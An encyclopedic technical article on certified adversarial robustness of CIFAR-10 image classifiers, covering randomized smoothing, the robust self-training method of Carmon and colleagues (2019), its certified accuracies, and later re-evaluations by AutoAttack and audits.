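# Robust self-training with randomized smoothing: the certified robustness results of Carmon and colleagues (2019)

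## Before May 2019: broken defenses and guarantees from Gaussian noise

Robust self-training is a method for training image classifiers to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs, using extra unlabeled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed it in May 2019 in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and used it to build two kinds of classifier. They could only measure how well the first kind held up against known attacks, but for the second they could prove, for each image, how large a change would leave the prediction the same. The proof came from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

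They tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 color images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers. A good ordinary network classifies about 95% of the test images correctly.

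That accuracy is brittle. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a deep network misclassify an image by adding a change that a person would hardly notice. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. An input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong is called an adversarial example.

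Any claim of resistance needs a limit on how much the attacker may change. Researchers mostly use two limits, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The $\ell_2$ radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the 3,072 values. The $\ell_\infty$ radius limits the largest change to any single value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by all 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

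An $\ell_2$ guarantee also implies an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee. If none of an image's 3072 values changes by more than 2/255, the whole change has $\ell_2$ norm at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 2/255\approx 0.435$. So a classifier that withstands every change up to $\ell_2$ radius 0.435 also withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 2/255. Carmon and colleagues rely on this conversion.

### Heuristic and certified defenses

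Most early defenses were heuristic, meaning that their designers measured robustness only against the attacks they tried, and many were later broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defenses from a single 2018 conference. They broke six completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits that each original paper had set for the attacker. Seven of the nine made adversarial examples hard for standard attacks to find but did not eliminate them. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated as it learns, was among the defenses they did not break. But Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker has the easier job, because an attacker needs only one working attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

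A certified defense provides a proof, for a given image, that no change below a certain size alters the prediction. The usual score is certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a proof that covers every change smaller than $r$.

Before smoothing, such proofs came from analyzing the inside of the network, which became impractical as networks grew. Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists within the radius, but Cohen and colleagues report that nobody had scaled them beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Faster methods work layer by layer, computing an outer bound on what an attacker could make each layer produce. Because this bound can include outputs that no attacker could cause, these methods sometimes fail to certify a safe image. None of them had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, the standard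 large collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest rival that Cohen and colleagues tested needed such heavy regularization during training that many of the network's filters went to zero.

### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing skips this analysis and treats the network as a black box. Take any trained network $f$, the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the image's 3,072 values, record the class that $f$ returns, and repeat. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

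$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\varepsilon)=c),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is far larger than the attacks it guards against. With $\sigma=0.25$, the noise vector has a typical length of about $0.25\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 14$, about thirty times the radius of 0.435. A small malicious shift therefore hardly moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the vote shares cannot change by much.

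Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much. Suppose $f$ gives the top class to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and gives any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same class for every changed image $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. The theorem holds for any $f$, including a network of any size or design.

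In practice nobody bothers to estimate $p_B$ separately. All the other classes together have probability at most $1-p_A$, and since $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A)=-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, putting $1-p_A$ in place of $p_B$ leaves

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

This loosens the bound only slightly because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the votes that don't go to the top class tend to go to a single runner-up.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Suppose an attacker shifts $x$ by $\delta$. The noisy copies then form the same cloud as before, but centered on $x+\delta$. We know only that $f$ assigns class A to at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so we look for the base classifier with that property that assigns class A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about optimal statistical tests, shows that this worst-case classifier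 is linear. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, and it assigns class A to the side that the attacker is moving away from.

With a flat boundary the problem has only one dimension left. The boundary lies at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, and the attacker's shift uses up $\|\delta\|_2$ of that distance. Class A's share of the vote falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

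which stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A real network can do no worse than this worst case. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, later found a more concise proof, which shows that a class's vote share, once converted by $\Phi^{-1}$, cannot change faster than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

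Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same vote probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its prediction, so no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. A particular smoothed network may still keep its prediction beyond $R$. Cohen and colleagues constructed an example in which the smoothed classifier makes the same prediction for every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

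Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived the first robustness guarantee based on added noise. They treated the pixels of an image like the records in a private database, where noise limits how much a small change can affect the output, and produced the first certified defense that ran at ImageNet scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, then proved a better bound using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They also combined the noise with stability training, which penalizes a network when its output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean one.

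Both earlier bounds are loose. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and a network assigns 95.9% of an input's noisy copies to the top class and the rest to a single runner-up. For this network, the certified radius is about 0.13 with the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues, about 0.35 with that of Li and colleagues, and 0.435 with that of Cohen and colleagues.

### From votes to a certificate

The theorem needs $p_A$, and for a neural network there is no way to compute it exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

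1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as the guess.
2. Classify a much larger, fresh set of noisy copies and count how many agree with the guess.
3. Turn that count into a lower bound on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. The bound is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for estimating a proportion from a count.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the lower bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

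Step 2 uses fresh samples because a count that helped to choose the class would be biased toward that class. If step 1 picks the wrong class, that class will rarely win a majority in step 2, so the procedure will usually abstain.

Carmon and colleagues ran CERTIFY with $\sigma=0.25$, 10,000 samples in step 2 and $\alpha=0.001$. To certify a radius of 0.435 for an image, they need $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=0.435/0.25=1.74$, so the lower bound on $p_A$ must be at least about 0.959. The bound is always somewhat below the observed share, so roughly 9,650 of the 10,000 noisy copies must agree, and a network that is right on only 95% of them falls short.

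The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the strongest possible conclusion is $p_A\ge 0.001^{1/10000}\approx 0.9993$, which gives a radius of about 0.80. Using 100,000 copies takes ten times the computation but raises this maximum only to about 0.95. At a radius of 0.435, the extra samples help even less, because they lower the required agreement only from about 96.5% to 96.1%.

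The guarantee is statistical. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which means at most ten wrong certificates on average over 10,000 test images. Cohen and colleagues found that strictly correcting for this made a negligible difference to certified accuracy. The main drawback is that certification is slow. With 100,000 samples, one CIFAR-10 image took them 15 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 42 hours for the full test set.

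The procedure is still in use. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports that a run over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, with the same 100 and 10,000 samples per image, took about two hours. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) still describe smoothing as one of the leading approaches to certification, and sampling as its main burden. They train a second network to predict the result of the vote in one pass, and come within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy that sampling gives.

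### The record to beat

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is only worth having if the network copes well with noise. An ordinary network has never seen images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs, a 110-layer residual network, on noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 training images. They got these certified accuracies, in percent:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
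|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 |

The column for radius 0 shows plain accuracy, which falls steadily as the noise grows. More noise increases the radius for a given vote share, but it also makes the images harder to recognize. The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. At $\sigma=0.25$, no image can get a radius of 1.0, however good the network is. With the best noise level for each radius, the record certified accuracy before May 2019 was 61% at radius 0.25 and 43% at radius 0.5.

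### Why more data might help

Smoothing had reduced certified robustness to training a network that classifies well under noise. More training data was an obvious thing to try, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave a particular reason to expect it to help. Under attack, its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all training images correctly but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images.

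Schmidt and colleagues then showed that this can happen when there are too few training examples, whatever the training method. They studied an artificial problem in which each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. With suitable settings, a single labeled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. Learning a classifier that resists $\ell_\infty$ changes of a fixed size takes many more examples, a number that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. With substantially fewer, no learning algorithm does meaningfully better than a coin flip under attack.

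In the same Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples need no labels, which matters because labels are the expensive part of a dataset. Robustness mostly requires predictions to stay stable around natural images, and it is not obvious that teaching this takes labels. The number of labels that suffices for ordinary accuracy also suffices for high robust accuracy, provided there are enough unlabeled examples, which the classifier labels for itself. The total number of examples rises only by a constant factor, which in their proof is 72 relative to their corresponding guarantee for fully labeled data. Uesato and colleagues independently reached much the same conclusion in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), where they showed that one labeled example plus on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabeled ones is enough.

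Later theory suggests that this is not specific to Gaussian data. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) made no assumption about the distribution of the data. They found that robust learning can need arbitrarily fewer labels when unlabeled examples replace labeled ones, with about the same total amount of data. If no classifier in the family under study is perfectly robust, the saving in labels comes with a weaker guarantee, of an error up to about three times the best achievable.

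The evidence was weaker in 2019 because both Gaussian results concern $\ell_\infty$ changes to idealized data, whereas smoothing certifies $\ell_2$ changes to photographs. Whether unlabeled images would change the 61% and 43% figures still had to be tested experimentally.

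## May 2019: the method and its certified accuracies

Yair Carmon, Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and John Duchi of Stanford ran the test with Ludwig Schmidt of UC Berkeley, who was first author of the 2018 work on why robustness needs more data. Carmon and Raghunathan contributed equally. The group added 500,000 unlabeled images to the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 training images and trained a network for smoothing on all of them. The network reached a certified accuracy of 63.8% at $\ell_2$ radius 0.435, compared with 58.6% for the same kind of network trained on the labeled images alone.

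### Robust self-training in three steps

Self-training is one of the oldest ways to use unlabeled data. A first model labels the new examples, and a second model learns from them. Ordinarily both models use the same training method, but Carmon and colleagues use a different one for each:

1. Train a first network on the labeled images for ordinary accuracy.
2. Let this network label every unlabeled image. These labels are called pseudo-labels.
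3. Train a second network with a robust loss on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images together.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of labeled images and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of pseudo-labeled ones, with each image $x$ paired with its label $y$. Step 3 minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}}\ell_\theta(x,y)\;+\;w\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}}\ell_\theta(x,y),$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the robust loss of a network with parameters $\theta$, and $w$ sets how much a pseudo-labeled image counts. A $w$ below 1 makes sense if the extra images are less relevant than the originals or have less accurate labels.

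The first network doesn't need to be robust, because it only labels images that nobody has tampered with, and robust training would make those labels less accurate. It classified 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 77.9% for the smoothed classifier trained on the labeled images alone. If those rates carried over to the new images, the first network would mislabel about one image in 25, and the smoothed classifier more than one in five.

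The method works with any robust loss. Carmon and colleagues used adversarial training to produce the heuristic defense RST-adv and stability training to produce the certified model RST-stab.

### The stability loss

Write $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the class probabilities that the network outputs for image $x$. The loss behind RST-stab is

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

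with $\beta=6$ and $\sigma=0.25$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean image, which shrinks as the network gives the labeled class a higher probability. The second term compares the output on the clean image with the output on noisy copies. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart.

For example, take a problem with two classes and a network that gives the right class a probability of 90% on the clean image but only 60% on a noisy copy. The cross-entropy term is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$. The KL divergence is about 0.23, and multiplying by 6 gives 1.36. So nearly all of the loss comes from the difference between the two predictions, although the network classifies both versions correctly. A smoothing certificate depends only on which class the network picks for each noisy copy, and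 this copy already counts toward the right class. Reducing the loss still means widening the margin, so that the network misclassifies fewer of the other noisy copies.

Cohen and colleagues had trained their network differently. They treated each noisy copy as one more labeled training image and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{N}(x,\sigma^2 I)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big].$$

In this noise training, the network learns the label from noisy images and never trains on clean ones. Stability training uses the label only for the clean image and trains the network to give the same output on noisy copies, even if that output is wrong. The second term of the loss therefore needs no label. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that noise training could be improved.

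### Choosing 500,000 images

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79,302,017 color pictures that its makers gathered by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of the collection, so the rest is a natural source of similar images. But most of the collection's pictures show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and their keywords are unreliable labels.

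Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to pick out relevant images. It had the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for everything else. For the eleventh class, they drew a million random images whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The trained classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy.

Since CIFAR-10 came from the same collection, its test images could easily have ended up in the training data. To prevent this, the group removed every picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of $2000/255\approx 7.8$ of any test image, about 18 times the radius of 0.435. They checked by eye that pictures farther away looked substantially different. The filter removed about 13.5 million pictures and left 65,807,640. The test images still had one minor influence, because the group used them, along with other images, to decide when to stop training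 the selection classifier.

For each of the ten classes, Carmon and colleagues then kept the 50,000 images that the selection classifier assigned to it with the highest confidence. The resulting set is ten times the size of the original training set and roughly balanced between classes. It contains visible mistakes, and many of the images labeled as frogs or deer show neither animal. They guessed that 90 to 95% of the images were relevant. They chose not to tune the selection further, partly because other applications of the method would also have to handle some irrelevant data.

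The images are unlabeled in the sense that nobody labeled them by hand. However, labels influenced which images were included, because the selection classifier learned from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. A separate network with 96.0% accuracy, trained only on CIFAR-10, generated the pseudo-labels.

### Training and certification

Both the pseudo-labeling network and the final one were Wide ResNet 28-10s, residual networks with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. Each training batch held 128 original images and 128 pseudo-labeled ones. Because the pseudo-labeled set was ten times larger, each of its images appeared a tenth as often, which had the same effect as setting $w=0.1$. Over 156,000 training steps, the network trained on each original image about 400 times and each pseudo-labeled image about 40 times.

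The comparison model, Baseline-stab, used the same network, loss and settings but only the 50,000 labeled images. It trained for 19,500 steps, an eighth as many. Carmon and colleagues also tried training it two and four times as long and saw no improvement when they certified a tenth of the data.

They ran CERTIFY with the settings given earlier, including 10,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate the vote share. Training RST-stab took 40 hours and certification took 19, each on two graphics cards. They trained each model three times and reported the median, with half the gap between the best and worst runs as the margin.

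### The certified accuracies

Carmon and colleagues showed most of their CIFAR-10 results as a curve of certified accuracy against $\ell_2$ radius. They gave exact figures for radius 0.435, where a guarantee also covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 2/255, so they could compare their models with defenses built for $\ell_\infty$ changes. Wong and colleagues had published a single network and an ensemble, both with guarantees from a mathematical relaxation of the network. Gowal and colleagues had used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of the network can take.

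| Model | Certified accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 (%) | Standard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RST-stab | 63.8 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 0.3 |
| Baseline-stab | 58.6 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.1 |
| Wong and colleagues, single | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| Wong and colleagues, ensemble | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0 | 70.2 |

RST-stab and the ensemble are tied on certified accuracy, since the 0.2-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between training runs. RST-stab's standard accuracy is 16.6 points higher, but the ensemble certifies nearly every image that it classifies correctly.

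The comparison is somewhat harsh on RST-stab because its $\ell_2$ guarantee covers much more than the $\ell_\infty$ limit requires. An attacker limited to 2/255 can change each value by two brightness levels, while the $\ell_2$ guarantee also covers a change of up to about 110 levels to a single value. The comparison is lenient in another respect, because the guarantees of Wong and colleagues are certain, while those from smoothing carry the small chance of error.

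Adding the 500,000 images raised certified accuracy by 5.2 points, or about 520 of the 10,000 test images. Part of the gain came from better classification, since standard accuracy rose by 2.8 points. But the share of correctly classified images that received a certificate also rose, from 75% to 79%. If that share had stayed at 75%, certified accuracy would have risen by only about 2 points.

When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same images without noise, its standard accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.4%. This small gain fits the theory from the Gaussian model, in which robustness needs many more examples than standard accuracy does.

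They also tried two other ways to get the gain. One was to skip the pseudo-labels and apply the KL term, which needs no label, directly to the extra images, as in virtual adversarial training, a method for learning from unlabeled data. This helped much less, and robust self-training was 3 to 6 points ahead across the certified and heuristic versions. Carmon and colleagues suggested that accurate pseudo-labels give the network a direct training signal, whereas a network in robust training never becomes accurate enough for its own predictions to serve as one.

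The other alternative Carmon and colleagues tried was making more varied copies of the labeled images, using Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of distortions. Both help in ordinary training, where AutoAugment brings the same network to 97.4% accuracy, but they made essentially no difference in certified training.

### Where the lead over earlier smoothing came from

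Carmon and colleagues report that RST-stab beat Cohen and colleagues' previous record for certified $\ell_2$ accuracy by about 10 points. The lead varies widely with the radius, from about 4 points at radius 0 (80.7% against 77%) to about 16 points at radius 0.435. The baseline for the 16-point lead is the 47.8% that Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) measured, in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, for a noise-trained network whose scores at other radii match those of Cohen and colleagues.

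The extra images account for only part of RST-stab's lead over the old record. RST-stab beats Baseline-stab by 3 to 5 points depending on the radius, and at radius 0.435 that is about a third of the total lead. Baseline-stab was well ahead of the old record without the extra images because it used a different training configuration, the stability loss and a larger network. To separate these effects, Carmon and colleagues trained several more models on the labeled images alone, starting from the 110-layer network of Cohen and colleagues and changing one thing at a time.

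| Change | Effect on certified accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| New training configuration, such as a smoothly falling learning rate | +2 to 3 at most radii |
| Stability loss in place of noise training | +13 at radius 0.5, about −3 at radius 0 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 in place of the 110-layer network | about +2 |
| 500,000 pseudo-labeled images | +3 to 5 |

These figures can't be added together because they apply at different radii. The stability loss trades accuracy on clean images for larger certificates. On the Wide ResNet, noise training did better than stability training at radii below 0.25 and worse above it. A different $\beta$ would have changed this trade-off, but the group ran all its CIFAR-10 experiments with $\beta=6$.

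The gains don't sum correctly even at a single radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 42% at radius 0.5, and adding the gains in the first three rows would give 59 or 60%. Baseline-stab has all three changes but certifies only 58.6% at the smaller radius of 0.435, so it can certify at most 58.6% at 0.5, because certified accuracy never rises with the radius. The figures must be rough, or some of them overlap. The gain from the images is more reliable, since it comes from comparing two models with the same network and loss.

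### A conflicting result on stability training

The largest entry in that breakdown, the 13 points from the stability loss, did not hold up in a later comparison. Jeong and colleagues tested several training methods for smoothing on CIFAR-10 with the 110-layer network and $\sigma=0.25$, and found almost no benefit from stability training:

| Certified accuracy (%) at $\ell_2$ radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.435 ($\ell_\infty$ 2/255) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
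|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 76.6 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 42.2 | 25.1 |
| Stability training | 73.0 | 58.9 | 47.0 | 42.9 | 26.8 |

The pattern is the same as in 2019, with losses at small radii and gains at large ones. The loss at radius 0 is also about the same, at 3.6 points, but the gain at radius 0.5 is 0.7 points instead of 13. At radius 0.435, their stability-trained network is 11.6 points below Baseline-stab, although both were trained on the same 50,000 images.

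Two of the differences in setup can't explain this. The networks differ, but Carmon and colleagues saw their 13-point gain on the 110-layer network too. Jeong and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and Carmon and colleagues used 10,000, but more copies can only help certified accuracy.

The loss is a more likely cause. Jeong and colleagues gave the stability term a weight of 2 instead of 6 and measured disagreement with cross-entropy instead of KL divergence. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target output, so it also penalizes uncertain predictions.

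The lower weight can't be the full explanation. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) had already tested the cross-entropy version with weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and kept the one with the largest average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. At $\sigma=0.25$ they chose 2, so a weight of 5, close to the 6 that Carmon and colleagues used, did worse in Jeong and Shin's setup.

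The cross-entropy version also seems fragile. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Jeong and colleagues kept the weight at 2 and raised the noise to $\sigma=0.5$. Accuracy at radius 0 fell to 8.6%, compared with 36.5% for noise training. It may be that only the KL version can work with a heavy weight, but the evidence on the entropy term is mixed. Jeong and Shin tested a related loss on the handwritten digits of MNIST and found that cross-entropy worked better than KL divergence, which often pushed the outputs toward equal probabilities for every class when the weight was large.

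The training schedule may also matter. Jeong and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold every 50 epochs and used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.0001. Carmon and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly and used a weight decay five times as large. This configuration added only 2 to 3 points with noise training, but it could matter more for a loss that is harder to optimize.

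Jeong and Shin explained the weak results differently. Stability training requires one network to do well on both clean and noisy images, which they considered harder than doing well on noisy images alone. Their own loss drops the clean image and only penalizes differences between the predictions on noisy copies and the average of those predictions. On the 110-layer network, with no extra data, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 42.2% to 57.6%. So a penalty on disagreement under noise can produce a gain as large as the one from 2019. But the loss of Carmon and colleagues also requires the network to do well on both kinds of image, and it worked for them. Neither later paper tested the KL version with a weight of 6, so the cause of the conflicting results remains unknown.

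## What a certificate adds to a robustness claim

Carmon and colleagues also used the 500,000 images to train RST-adv, the heuristic half of the 2019 work. Its loss resembles the stability loss, but the KL term compares the model's output on the clean image with its output on the worst altered copy within a limit, instead of on noisy copies. Nobody can compute that worst copy exactly, so they approximated it by repeatedly moving the pixels in the direction that most increased the disagreement and pulling the change back whenever it exceeded the limit. The limit was an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight brightness levels.

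They then attacked the finished network in several ways. It classified 62.5% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack, which they had tuned against RST-adv, and 89.7% when the images were unaltered. TRADES, an existing form of adversarial training that uses nearly the same loss on the labeled images alone, scored 55.4% under attack and 84.9% on unaltered images. Carmon and colleagues attribute the 7-point gain under attack to the unlabeled images. But those images don't provide robustness on their own, since the ordinary network that reached 96.4% accuracy by training on all of them scored 0% under attack.

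RST-stab has a certified accuracy of 63.8% at 2/255. This score can't be compared with the one from the other half of the work, even though the two numbers are close.

### Upper and lower bounds

The score under attack and the certified accuracy are hard to compare, partly because the radius is four times larger for RST-adv. They also bound the true robust accuracy from opposite sides. True robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within that radius. A score under attack can only overestimate this share, because a better attack may succeed on more images. Apart from sampling error, certified accuracy can only underestimate it, because a classifier may also withstand changes that the proof doesn't cover.

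The scores above, together with accuracy on clean images, leave these ranges for the true robust accuracy:

| Model | $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RST-adv | 0 to 89.7% | 0 to 62.5% |
| RST-stab | 63.8 to 80.7% | 0 to 80.7% |

The ranges overlap in both columns, so these scores don't establish which model is more robust at either radius. RST-adv's actual robust accuracy is very unlikely to be near zero, but no proof rules this out.

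Certifying RST-stab against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 would settle part of the robustness question, but the 2019 settings can't do this through an $\ell_2$ certificate. Covering every such change takes an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$, and those settings can certify at most 0.80.

More sampling is not a practical solution. At $\sigma=0.25$, certifying a radius of 1.74 would require about four trillion noisy copies of one image, all with the same prediction. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, timed 100,000 copies at 9.8 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, one certificate would take about 12 years.

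More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but greatly reduces accuracy. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with three networks that Salman and colleagues had trained for $\sigma=1$. Certified accuracy was 18 to 23% at radius 1.5 and 11 to 17% at radius 2.0, so at radius 1.74 it must be between 11 and 23%.

### What stronger attacks did to the heuristic score

The 62.5% figure was the best available estimate for less than a year. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defense (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). Two attacks follow the network's gradients and adjust their own step size. Another looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the last uses random search without gradients. An image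 counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Using a variety of attacks matters because a standard gradient attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. These attacks usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which rounds to zero when a network assigns its predicted class a probability very close to 1. The attack then has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this by multiplying the network's raw outputs by a large constant, which doesn't change its predictions. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs.

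Their results for RST-adv and five other CIFAR-10 defenses are below. The other five are the original adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, TRADES, a network adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet, and two newer defenses, one by Zhang and Xu and one by Wang and Zhang. All figures are for a radius of 8/255, except the one for TRADES, which is for the almost identical 0.031.

| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Difference (points) |
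|---|---|---|---|
| RST-adv | 62.5 | 59.53 | −2.97 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 57.4 | 54.92 | −2.48 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | −3.35 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 36.45 | −32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 26.93 | −39.97 |

Adversarial training lost a modest amount of robust accuracy. RST-adv kept a lead of about 6.5 points over TRADES, so most of the benefit of the unlabeled images was real. Other defenses did much worse. Thirteen of the 49 models lost more than 10 points, eight lost more than 30, and two ended at 0%.

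The re-test also changed the ranking. The defenses of Zhang and Xu and of Wang and Zhang had both beaten RST-adv on reported figures. Afterward, RST-adv ranked first among the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and those two were far behind even the original adversarial training. In 2019, nobody could have predicted from the published scores alone which of these defenses would hold up.

### What it takes to refute a certificate

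A new attack cannot invalidate a valid certificate, because the proof covers every change within the radius. To lower the 63.8% certified accuracy, a critic would have to find a mistake in the proof or the code, or show that some certificates came from unlucky noise samples.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, distinguish the two kinds of claim by the evidence needed to refute them. A single adversarial example can't refute a heuristic score of 62.5%, because that score already means attacks succeed on some images. But a single adversarial example inside a certified radius contradicts that certificate, so a certified claim is much easier to refute if it is false.

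One model in the AutoAttack study, a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, has both an attack-based score and a certified score at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. Its designers had trained it to be certifiable and reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, while a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true accuracy under attack is known to within 0.64 points. RST-adv's score of 59.53% has no proven lower bound of this kind.

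A certificate also gives information about individual images, which an average score does not. To test this, Jung and Szyller created weak spots by giving a wrong label to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that another model placed close to a decision boundary. After training, they took the mislabeled images whose wrong label the network had learned and searched for small changes that would make the network predict the original label.

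On networks trained with the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, they succeeded on 91% of these images within 8/255, while a conventional attack at the same radius succeeded on only 37% of ordinary images. With TRADES, the rates were 64% and 39%. The networks' accuracy under attack on the normal test set barely changed, so a standard evaluation would have missed the problem.

For a smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$, the average certified radius was 0.061 on planted images and 0.449 on ordinary ones. The attacks restored the original label of 27% of the planted images, but only with changes outside the certified radius. The auditors had picked the weakest images they could find, so the 91% figure does not estimate how ordinary photographs fare. The small radii were useful because they identified the fragile images without any attack.

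### The limits of the certificate

The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies of an image, not to a single run of the RST-stab network on the clean image. With the 2019 settings, each certificate takes 10,100 evaluations of the network, or about 7 seconds on two graphics cards.

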